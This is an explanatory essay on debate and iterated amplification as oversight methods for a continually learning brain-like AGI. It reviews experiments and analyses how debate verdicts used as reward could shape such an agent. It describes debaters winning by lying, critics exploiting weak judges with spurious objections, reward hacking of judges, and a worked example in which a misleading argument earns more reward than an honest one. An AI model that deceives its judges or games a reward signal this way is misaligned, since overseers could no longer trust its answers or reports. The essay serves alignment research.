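# Debate and iterated amplification for a single brain-like AGI that learns throughout its life

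## What is a brain-like AGI, and how would it learn?

Debate and iterated amplification, both proposed in 2018 papers, are methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge picks the winner, which receives the reward. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by consulting many copies of a weaker model. Developers train a new model to give those answers directly, then repeat the process with the new model. Both methods suit a system that its developers can stop, copy and retrain at will, but it is much less clear that they suit an agent that learns all the time, as people do, and whose knowledge, skills and goals come from one continuous history.

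Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has described such an agent in detail and calls it brain-like AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can figure things out and get things done about as broadly as adult humans can. A brain-like AGI would do so with roughly the learning algorithms of the human brain, which engineers might copy from neuroscience or discover independently. Even so, Byrnes expects it to have radically nonhuman motivations unless someone works out how to prevent them.

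No brain-like AGI exists yet. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, Byrnes calls it a yet-to-be-invented variation on a known family of algorithms. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could be more or less. Others think that language models will get there first. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview programme *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes in early 2026 that current systems looked to him "on pace to steadily surpass the human brain", though he granted that Byrnes was probably right about how differently brains work. Byrnes replied that language models have shortcomings that will never go away. It is reasonable to ask what debate or amplification would do to a brain-like agent whether Byrnes or Shapira is right about which kind of AI will come first.

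### The parts of the agent

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems and defends this division in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises it, a learning subsystem acquires everything it knows within the animal's lifetime, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. In an AGI, programmers would write most of the steering subsystem as ordinary code. The agent has four main components, three of them learned.

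The world model stores predictions about which things go together and what follows what. It learns by predicting sensory input and correcting itself when a prediction is wrong. If a ball bounces unexpectedly, for example, the agent expects the bounce next time. Nobody labels the entries. Byrnes doubts that people could keep up with them by inspecting them, since there would be millions, understanding even one may take careful study, and they would keep changing while the agent ran.

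A planner draws on the world model to produce thoughts, which here include recalling a memory, forming a plan, wondering about something, or issuing a command to stand up. The world model limits which thoughts are possible. For example, someone looking at an empty desk can't sincerely think that they are looking at a cat on it. Within those limits, reinforcement learning, or learning from reward by trial and error, determines which thoughts the planner produces.

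The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward a thought, plan or situation leads to. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* (last revised June 2026), Byrnes places it among hundreds or thousands of similar predictors, each trained on a different signal, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or the stress hormone cortisol. He calls their combined outputs a scorecard. The scorecard gives hand-written code a fixed list of numbers to read, since such code cannot read a world model whose concepts the agent invented for itself.

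The last part is the reward function, the code that sends the agent a number for how well things are going now. Programmers can write any reward function they like, and according to Byrnes, everything the agent ever wants comes from it, directly or through learning. For example, he says that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would emit random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero. He thinks that the wrong reward function would produce an AGI indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody yet knows the right one. One candidate for the reward is the verdict of a debate.

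### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a brain-like AGI is looking for a bug in some software. Byrnes's account of the brain would apply as follows.

1. The planner settles on a thought, say "I will search the log for the first error".
2. The value function and the other predictors grade the thought. They need no action to have happened yet, because the thought itself, with all the concepts active in it, is their input.
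3. The steering code combines the scorecard with whatever direct evidence it has, such as a test result, and outputs one overall signal of good or bad. Byrnes calls this signal valence.
4. If the valence is high, the thought persists, drives action and brings up further thoughts. If it is low, the agent drops the thought and the planner produces another.
5. All three learned parts adjust. The predictors move towards the signals that they should have predicted, the planner becomes more likely to produce thoughts that score well, and the world model absorbs whatever the agent has just observed.

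In the third step, the steering code usually has no direct evidence about how a plan is going, so it passes the value function's guess through as the valence. Byrnes gives the example of going upstairs to fetch a sweater. During the thirty-second climb, the person is no warmer yet, and only the learned guess keeps them walking. Once the sweater is on, innate circuitry detects the warmth and sets the valence itself instead of using the guess.

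The fourth step departs from textbook reinforcement learning, in which reward depends on the state of the world and the action taken. In Byrnes's model, reward also depends on what the agent is thinking, and the agent selects its thoughts the same way it selects its actions. For example, someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, and keeps the idea they value more. Byrnes argues that the two thoughts come one after the other because each uses much of the same network, so they would interfere if they ran together. Reward therefore shapes the agent's behaviour and also which considerations come to its mind and which ones it drops half-formed. This matters a good deal for a scheme that rewards arguments.

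### Reward prediction error

The fifth step needs a rule for how far to adjust. The usual one works from the reward prediction error, the gap between how well things were going to turn out according to the last estimate and how well they look now. Daw, in *RL in the Brain*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard form:

δ(t) = [r(t) + V(t+1)] − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the value estimate at that time, and V(t+1) is the estimate one step later. The later estimate stands in for all the rewards still to come, so the agent can learn without waiting for them. Suppose the debugging agent values its position at 4 while it searches the log, then finds a suspicious line and values the new position at 7. No reward has arrived, so the error is 0 + 7 − 4 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for searching the log rises from 4 to 4.3. If the line then proves harmless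 and the agent values its next position at 2, the next error is 0 + 2 − 7 = −5, and the estimate for having found such a line goes down.

The idea has well-known biological support. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence*, a book excerpt, describes how Wolfram Schultz's group recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to associate a visual cue with a treat. After learning, the neurons released extra dopamine at the cue instead of the treat, and when the treat failed to follow, they fired below their background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised this pattern as this kind of prediction error. Neuroscientists still argue about that account. On a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, discussed his work reassessing it. An engineer could program the rule whatever dopamine turns out to do, but if dopamine does something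 else, "brain-like" would mean something different.

Byrnes changes one part of the textbook rule. He thinks that value in the brain predicts something close to the next hard reward, whenever it comes, rather than the sum of all future rewards. In his toy version, the error is V(t+1) − V(t) when the steering code defers to the guess, and r(t) − V(t) when it overrides the guess. As evidence, he says that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurt for twenty. He doesn't think this choice matters much.

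It matters more how far back in time the system can learn from a single reward. In the simplest textbook systems, learning extends back one more time step with each attempt. At a third of a second per step, a person would have to take about ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. People can learn much faster because a concept such as "I'm getting lunch" stays active from the bus ride to the restaurant until the first bite. The value function can associate the reward with that concept, sometimes after a single experience, and then assign value to any later plan that includes it.

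### The contrast with language models

Developers usually train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then train it further to be useful. They then fix its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that updating the model means retraining it on what it already learned together with the new material. During use, new information goes into the model's context, the text it is processing, and does not change the weights.

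To show how a brain-like AGI differs from a language model, Byrnes imagines an AGI that encounters two claims that seem to conflict: demand curves usually slope down, yet many studies find that minimum wages do not cause unemployment. A language model's weights change if it encounters the conflict during training, but during use only its temporary internal activity changes. A brain-like AGI has no separate training phase, so it would always reconcile the claims by the same process and build on the result from then on. This is continual learning, and Byrnes compares lacking it to having total amnesia for new events. He also told Liron that language models get their power mainly from imitating what people wrote, while brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and planning.

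The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 blur these distinctions. Their developers now train them with heavy reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, as well as by imitation. Many agents keep notes between sessions, which Transformer compares to the clues that the amnesiac hero of *Memento* tattoos on his body. Some firms want to go further. Engram, a start-up, advertises models that are "always training", and Jessy Lin of the company explained in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the aim is to work new contexts into the weights themselves. Since this is a company describing its own product on an investor's podcast, it is weak evidence that the method works. Byrnes allows, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), that such a system might be possible, though its learning would then come from the code that keeps updating the weights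 rather than from imitation. Such a language model would also raise many of the difficulties that a brain-like AGI raises for debate and amplification.

### What debate and amplification assume

Debate and iterated amplification both rely on five things that developers can easily do with an ordinary language model: copy it, reset it, question it in isolation, train it in separate episodes, and replace it with a successor.

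A brain-like AGI can still be copied. It consists of a program and data, so its developers can save a snapshot of its whole learned state and run as many copies as they have chips for. Byrnes relies on this in his account of the economics, in which one long training run, like the decades it takes to raise and educate an adult, pays for itself across a thousand copies in a thousand jobs. Copies can also serve as the two opponents in debate and the many assistants in amplification, although they begin to diverge as soon as they run.

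Developers can also reset a brain-like AGI by restoring it from a snapshot, but this erases everything it has learned since, including whatever made it better at the job. Clearing a language model's context, by comparison, removes only the conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. If developers reset a brain-like AGI after every question, it would retain nothing it learned from answering them. Byrnes worries that if one firm pauses its AGI to inspect it, a less careful firm will let its own keep running, and the same worry applies to resets.

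Isolating the copies is harder. Amplification gives each copy a small subquestion and relies on the copy knowing little about the rest of the problem. With a snapshot, developers can keep one copy from seeing what another was asked, but each copy still has the memories and unfinished plans of the AGI's whole life. Since it picks its thoughts by value, its existing goals also influence what it thinks about when it gets the subquestion.

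In episodic training, each game of debate is a separate episode. The players argue, the judge gives a verdict, training updates the players, and the next game starts fresh. Programmers can run a brain-like AGI on that schedule, but they cannot easily stop learning from carrying over between games, because a verdict in one game changes the value of concepts that the agent will use in every later one. The agent could also plan across games, as people put a project down and return to it the following week.

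Succession is the hardest part of iterated amplification to apply to a brain-like AGI. Iterated amplification improves by training a new model each round to replace the last, whereas a brain-like AGI improves by continuing to learn throughout its life. A successor trained from scratch would need its own training run, which Byrnes guesses could take weeks to months, or years. A successor made by further training a copy would inherit its predecessor's motives along with its skills.

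## How does debate train an AI, and how often does the honest side win?

Training an AI on human feedback requires people who can tell good behaviour from bad. Often they can. Someone who can't do a backflip, for example, can still see whether a robot has done one. Feedback fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a second AI to point out the flaw, letting the first one reply, and continuing until the dispute comes down to something a person can judge.

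### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two players, Alice and Bob, who are usually two copies of one model.

1. Both players see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The instruction to the judge might be to pick the player "who said the most useful true thing".
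5. One player's gain is the other's loss (game theorists call this zero-sum), so each player learns to make its own win as likely as possible.

The model trains by self-play. It argues both sides of many questions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kinds of statement that led to wins. Alice only has to beat the current Bob, so the task gets harder roughly as fast as the players improve. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi in much the same way. To save human time, developers can train another model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most of the games. After training, they can skip the argument and take the model's opening answer.

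Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a player who lies is easy to beat. At the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both players would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The rules don't force either player to lie, and both may give the same answer. Only experiments can settle whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question.

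Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each of these statements might change the judge's verdict, so the game ends only when one player has no reply left that could change it, even if the judge feels sure earlier. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bob had already beaten her first answer. The players therefore follow a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. This keeps debates short, but the judge has to trust that two strong opponents picked the line that matters.

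### Narrowing a false claim to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with a debate about the number of primes below some limit. In a small version, Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test one number for primality, but doesn't have time to test all 100. Alice has to say how many of her 26 primes are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

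| Range in dispute | Alice's split | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 | 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 1 in 95–97, 1 in 98–100 | 98–100 |
| 98–100 | 1 in 98–99, 0 in 100 | 98–99 |
| 98–99 | 0 in 98, 1 in 99 | 99 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 99 is prime. The judge notices that 99 is 9 times 11, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so at least one is always false and Bob can challenge it. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the primes among the first billion numbers would take about thirty rounds.

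Bob could do this because he knew the true count for every range. In a real dispute he might not.

### What perfect play could settle

The prime-counting game is one case of a general result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. A computation usually counts as feasible in this field if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program and ask which questions such a judge can settle with different kinds of help.

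With no help, the judge can settle the questions in the class P, the ones it can work out for itself. If one AI gives an answer together with supporting evidence, and the judge only has to check them, the judge reaches the class NP. A large sudoku is a good example, since finding the solution may take very long but checking a completed grid is quick. Debate goes further, because a second player can reply. A debate in which Alice has a winning strategy fits the formula

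∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where q is the question, the x's are the statements in order, and H is the judge's program, which outputs 1 if Alice wins. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply Bob could make, she has a further statement, and so on, after which the judge decides for her. A single ∃ gives NP, and each extra turn adds a level of difficulty. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook theorem already shows that every PSPACE problem can take this form.

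Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. One problem in PSPACE is working out who wins from a given position in Go when the number of turns is limited. Solving it directly could mean searching an astronomical number of games, but two perfect players can settle it by playing one game, and a novice can count the score.

"Optimal play" requires each player to find the winning statement whenever one exists, however much computation that takes, and training must have produced such players. The judge must also apply the rules without error. A human judge may make mistakes, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The result is still a reason to think that a weak judge need not set a low limit on what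 a strong AI can learn to answer truthfully.

### A first test, with pixels for arguments

Language models in 2018 could not produce a serious argument, so the first experiment used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network as the judge. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given 6 non-black pixels chosen at random from an image, and 48.2% of the time when given 4.

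In the game, both players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose between the two claims. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with 6 pixels and on 85.2% with 4, where an image counted as an honest win only if the honest player beat all nine possible false claims. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player's share fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. Much of the gain therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit.

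The setting was about as favourable to debate as possible. Players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one. They also played close to perfectly, because a search program with full access to the judge tried 10,000 continuations before each move. Debaters who use words can make false claims, and they can't play as close to perfectly.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can win because the honest one doesn't know where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that a large program is safe to release and supports this with 1,000 statements about its parts. One statement is false, but Alice doesn't know which. Bob has good reason to think the program is unsafe, but each statement looks 99.9% likely to him. Whichever one he challenges, Alice will probably defend it and win. The judge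 could rule for Bob on the grounds that there must be a mistake somewhere, but then Bob could defeat every true argument of that length in the same way. Debate needs lying to be harder than refuting a lie, and in such a case it is easier.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains no advantage from exponential resources. The players argue about a computation that both could carry out. Alice writes down its steps, Bob reruns it and points to the first step where her version goes wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This works if there is a feasible sequence of steps that leads to the right answer and the judge can check each one. It doesn't cover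 a conclusion that a model reaches by trained intuition and can't lay out in such steps.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) tried to loosen that requirement by giving the players different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the game continues with that subclaim. In the software example, Bob would give each statement a probability of 99.9%. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 statements hold is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so Bob doesn't have to accept Alice's conclusion. To beat him, she would have to show that one of his estimates is clearly wrong, but she knows no more about the statements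 than he does.

They prove that an honest estimator in this game wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover, even when the argument is obfuscated. They also prove that an honest prover can always win if she can find a stable way to break up her claim, meaning one in which small errors in the estimates hardly change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 statements that must all be true is unstable, because tiny doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. A conclusion drawn from the average of 1,000 measurements is much more stable. The prover needs only one stable breakdown, but some true claims may have none that she can find efficiently, and then she loses although she is right. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could still make debate much less useful, depending on how many of the questions that people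 want answered have stable arguments.

These proofs also cover only the claim under dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that an honest verdict doesn't make the whole exchange safe, since a debater could win a correct verdict and still influence how the judge reads the evidence or decides later questions.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

The early experiments with language mostly used human debaters. The judge had to answer a hard comprehension question about a short story that only the debaters had read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that debates of one or two turns did not improve judges' accuracy in 2022. A 2023 study found a benefit from skilled human debaters but none when GPT-4 debated instead.

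In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from models. Their debaters argued for two rival answers over three rounds, with at most 900 words in total, and a tool marked every quotation that appeared in the story. For each speech, the debater model wrote 16 drafts and a second model chose the most persuasive. The main comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The model had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

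Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers in consultancy made it less accurate. This fits the central claim made in 2018 fairly well, because extra skill helped the debater with the true answer more than the debater with the false one.

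The quotation tool probably mattered a lot. Khan and colleagues say that without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge could not have found out. The tool kept debaters from faking evidence, as the unforgeable pixels did with MNIST. The best models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are also several generations old, and the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the text. A future AI is more likely to have an advantage in reasoning, which it can't pass on to the judge through quotations.

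### Judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues therefore widened the test in 2024 to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from a small open model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse after reading the debate. Even on the reading tasks, judges did better with the article itself than with any debate about it. Much of the apparent improvement in judgement in the earlier studies may have come from debaters giving judges text they were missing.

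Results from 2026 are more encouraging, at least for strong models. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge, who could see the problem, decided whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. In the main tests, debate raised the score by about 14 to 16 points for three pairs, compared with when the judge heard only the proposer, and made no significant difference for the other two.

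The three pairs that gained were the most capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In each, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections against the problem. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said and stopped checking for itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on a debate.

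Debate may help human judges where it doesn't help model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical developments that few people know of, such as mirror life. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. By design, about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had also compared judges with different prior beliefs, using claims about COVID-19. In the newer study, however, each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence their answer.

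Debate raised judges' accuracy by 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would get half of these questions right, so the judges ended less than 8 points above chance. With a single adviser (consultancy), accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate judges also started lower than the consultancy judges, so they had more mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0 and is no evidence of transfer. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

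Among the model judges in the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models started with far more knowledge than the human judges, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled.

### Whether the back-and-forth matters

In theory, debate works because it has many turns. Each reply narrows the dispute, as in the prime-counting game, until a weak judge can check what is left. In experiments, extra turns have mostly made no difference. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three turns to one and saw no significant change. Elasky and colleagues removed all rebuttals and found no measurable loss, so a single independent critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit.

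*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested where the benefit of debate comes from, using the same kind of reading task with a hidden story. A judge who heard one adviser was right 68% of the time. When the experimenters ran two separate consultations, one for each answer, and averaged the judge's verdicts, accuracy was 72%. It rose to 75% when the judge read both advisers' speeches side by side, although neither adviser had seen the other's. A debate, in which the advisers could reply to each other, reached 77%. Of the nine-point gain from one adviser to a debate, seven points therefore came from hearing both sides and at most two from refutation.

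Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When they deliberately weakened the judge so that it could hardly solve the problems on its own, adding a third turn, in which the first player answered the critic, made the verdicts more reliable and the trained model more accurate. With the normal judge, the third turn had no effect. The theory would predict this, since a judge who can nearly solve the problem has little need for narrowing. But three turns are far fewer than the polynomial number in the PSPACE result, and none of these experiments tests whether a language model can follow an honest line of argument through dozens of turns.

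### Training on the verdicts

Most of these studies prompted existing models to argue and never trained them on the outcome, although the 2018 proposal and the question of whether a verdict could serve as a reward are both about training. The one earlier attempt to train debaters on the outcome, in 2023, did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues got the first positive result. They taught a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate from existing transcripts, then trained it further by having it debate copies of itself. The model produced two versions of each speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, and the debate training used no answer key. The fully trained debater won 67% of its rounds against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge's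 accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story, and they did about as well before a judge they had not trained against. Advisers trained without an opponent became more convincing to their judge, but the judge did not become more accurate.

The most relevant training experiment so far was published in 2026 by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model with fixed weights acts as judge, voting eight times on whether her final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both parts and learns from both rewards. For comparison, the experimenters also trained Alice on the judge's votes without Bob. They used the problems' known answers only to measure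 the results.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its best level. Her best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than this small gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, and an agent that learns throughout its life never stops training.

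With no word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the experimenters had to hold him to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without restrictions on the players would usually produce a critic that exploits the judge. They report that this happened in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, where solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues, also in 2026, imitated training by picking the best of several critiques. They found that having a critic helped, but that making the critic better at winning added little.

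### How much a verdict is worth

Judges have been most accurate when one side could show them something they could check, such as a quotation from a hidden text, an input that breaks a program, or a skipped step in a calculation. They have been less accurate when they already had all the evidence and the critic saw no more in it than they did. Nobody has good figures for value judgements, open-ended research or long-term plans, because measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which these lack. The table shows how many points debate added over a single adviser in the experiments that allow the comparison.

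| Experiment | What the judge lacked | The single adviser | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The story | Wrong side half the time | 10 |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | The story | Wrong side half the time | 22 |
| Arnesen and colleagues, model judge | The story | Wrong side half the time | 9 |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Specialist knowledge | Wrong side half the time | 9 |
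| Elasky and colleagues, three pairs | Skill at code or puzzles | Defended its own solution | 14 to 16 (macro-F1) |
| Elasky and colleagues, two pairs | Skill at code | Defended its own solution | None |

Debate can easily beat a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone who consults an AI today is also hearing a single adviser. That AI, however, usually argues for the answer it thinks is right. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the text questions without an article and 71% of the questions with images. Judges tended to follow the adviser whether it was right or wrong. In these cases, they did about as well on average as judges of a comparable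 debate, and better on the reading questions.

Judges made different mistakes after a debate than after hearing the stronger model alone. They were much more likely to notice when the model had chosen a wrong answer, but somewhat less likely to agree when it had chosen correctly. Elasky and colleagues found a better tradeoff in their three successful pairs, where debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct ones. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a bad answer teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a good one withholds a reward the model had earned.

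A designer could also give rewards only when the judge is confident. In one version of the experiment by Khan and colleagues, dropping human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Carro and colleagues also found that confident verdicts were more reliable. But about a third of the questions, probably including many of the hardest, would then produce no reward.

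## Could a debate verdict serve as reward for an agent that never stops learning?

A verdict is a short message naming the winner of a debate. Its effect on a brain-like AGI depends on which part of the agent receives it. Programmers could send it as reward, use it as a training label for one of the predictors on the scorecard, or let the agent read it as it would any other news.

### Three places for a verdict to enter

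Suppose the agent argues that a software update is safe to release, and the judge rules in its favour. If the verdict serves as reward, the steering code immediately sends a positive number. The value function raises its estimate for the thoughts that were active during the debate, and the planner becomes more likely to produce them again. This changes what the agent wants. The reward also reinforces thoughts that the agent never put into words, even though the judge sees only the speeches.

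Byrnes calls the predictors on the scorecard Thought Assessors. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 5. The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* gives the example prediction "I'm likely to eat in the next 10 minutes". Programmers could add a predictor of whether a claim would survive a debate, and train it on verdicts. If it gives a claim 0.6 and the claim wins, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction to 0.64. This training alone doesn't make the agent want to win, since the predictor learns as much from a defeat as from a victory. The effect on the agent depends on how the steering code uses the prediction. If the code only logs it, developers can monitor it, but if the code adds half of it to the valence, the agent will favour thoughts that the predictor rates highly, including any that it rates too highly.

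If the agent only reads the verdict, only its world model changes at first. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala learns a fact, but their desires stay the same. The verdict can still affect the agent's decisions, depending on what it already wants. An agent that wanted the update to be safe would treat a lost debate as a reason to check the code again, while an agent that didn't care would learn only something about the judge.

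What an agent learns as news, without any reward attached, can probably still change what it wants. One reader commented on Byrnes's essay that hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had utilitarian intuitions, yet some people now feel them viscerally, because ideas they met often enough passed from their world model into their value function. Thousands of verdicts delivered as news might slowly change an agent's desires in the same way, without anyone programming the change. Even so, the judge's mistakes affect the agent much less directly when verdicts are news than when they are reward. Delivering verdicts as news also gives up most of the training that debate was meant to provide, and leaves the verdict as a kind of advice.

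### From verdict to value

Debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it uses the verdict as reward. The agent would then learn from it by temporal-difference learning, the usual name for adjusting each value estimate by a fraction α of the reward prediction error:

V(x) ← V(x) + α[r + V(x′) − V(x)]

Here x is the agent's current thought and x′ is the next one. The reward r is zero until the judge rules, so for most of a debate the agent learns from its own guess about how the judge will rule, and the verdict corrects that guess at the end.

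A line of argument can stay active in the agent's mind from the opening statement to the verdict, so the verdict can update its value directly. If we ignore for now anything that happens after the debate, the rule reduces to V ← V + α(r − V). For example, suppose a win gives a reward of +1 and a loss gives −1, α is 0.1, and a line of argument starts with a value of zero. Its value rises to 0.1 after one win and 0.19 after a second, then falls to 0.071 if the next debate is a loss. Over many debates, the value settles around the average reward.

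Suppose an honest line of argument wins 70% of the time against the opponents the agent meets, and a misleading one wins 75%.

- Honest: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × (−1) = 0.4
- Misleading: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5

Learning favours the misleading line. Changing the rewards for winning and losing wouldn't help, because as long as a win earns more than a loss, whichever line wins more often has the higher expected reward. An extra penalty for deception could reverse the order. If the agent lost more than 1.4 each time the misleading line failed, that line's expected reward would fall below the honest line's 0.4. But the judge would then have to distinguish a caught deceiver from an honest debater who lost, and this judge already misses the deception three times in four.

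By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 1,250 debates of each kind, all with known answers, to have a good chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points. The agent could come to favor the misleading line without any such test. If it kept trying both lines with a learning rate of 0.1, its two estimates would fluctuate a good deal, but the estimate for the misleading line would be higher nearly two-thirds of the time. With a rate of 0.01, the estimates would be steadier, and the misleading line's would be higher about 87% of the time.

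Average judge accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. In the best result from Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time. If a particular misleading tactic appeared in 5% of debates, a judge could reach that average by being right in only 25% of those debates and 91% of the rest. If the agent then learned to use the tactic in half of its debates, overall accuracy would fall to about 58%, with the judge's accuracy on each kind of debate unchanged.

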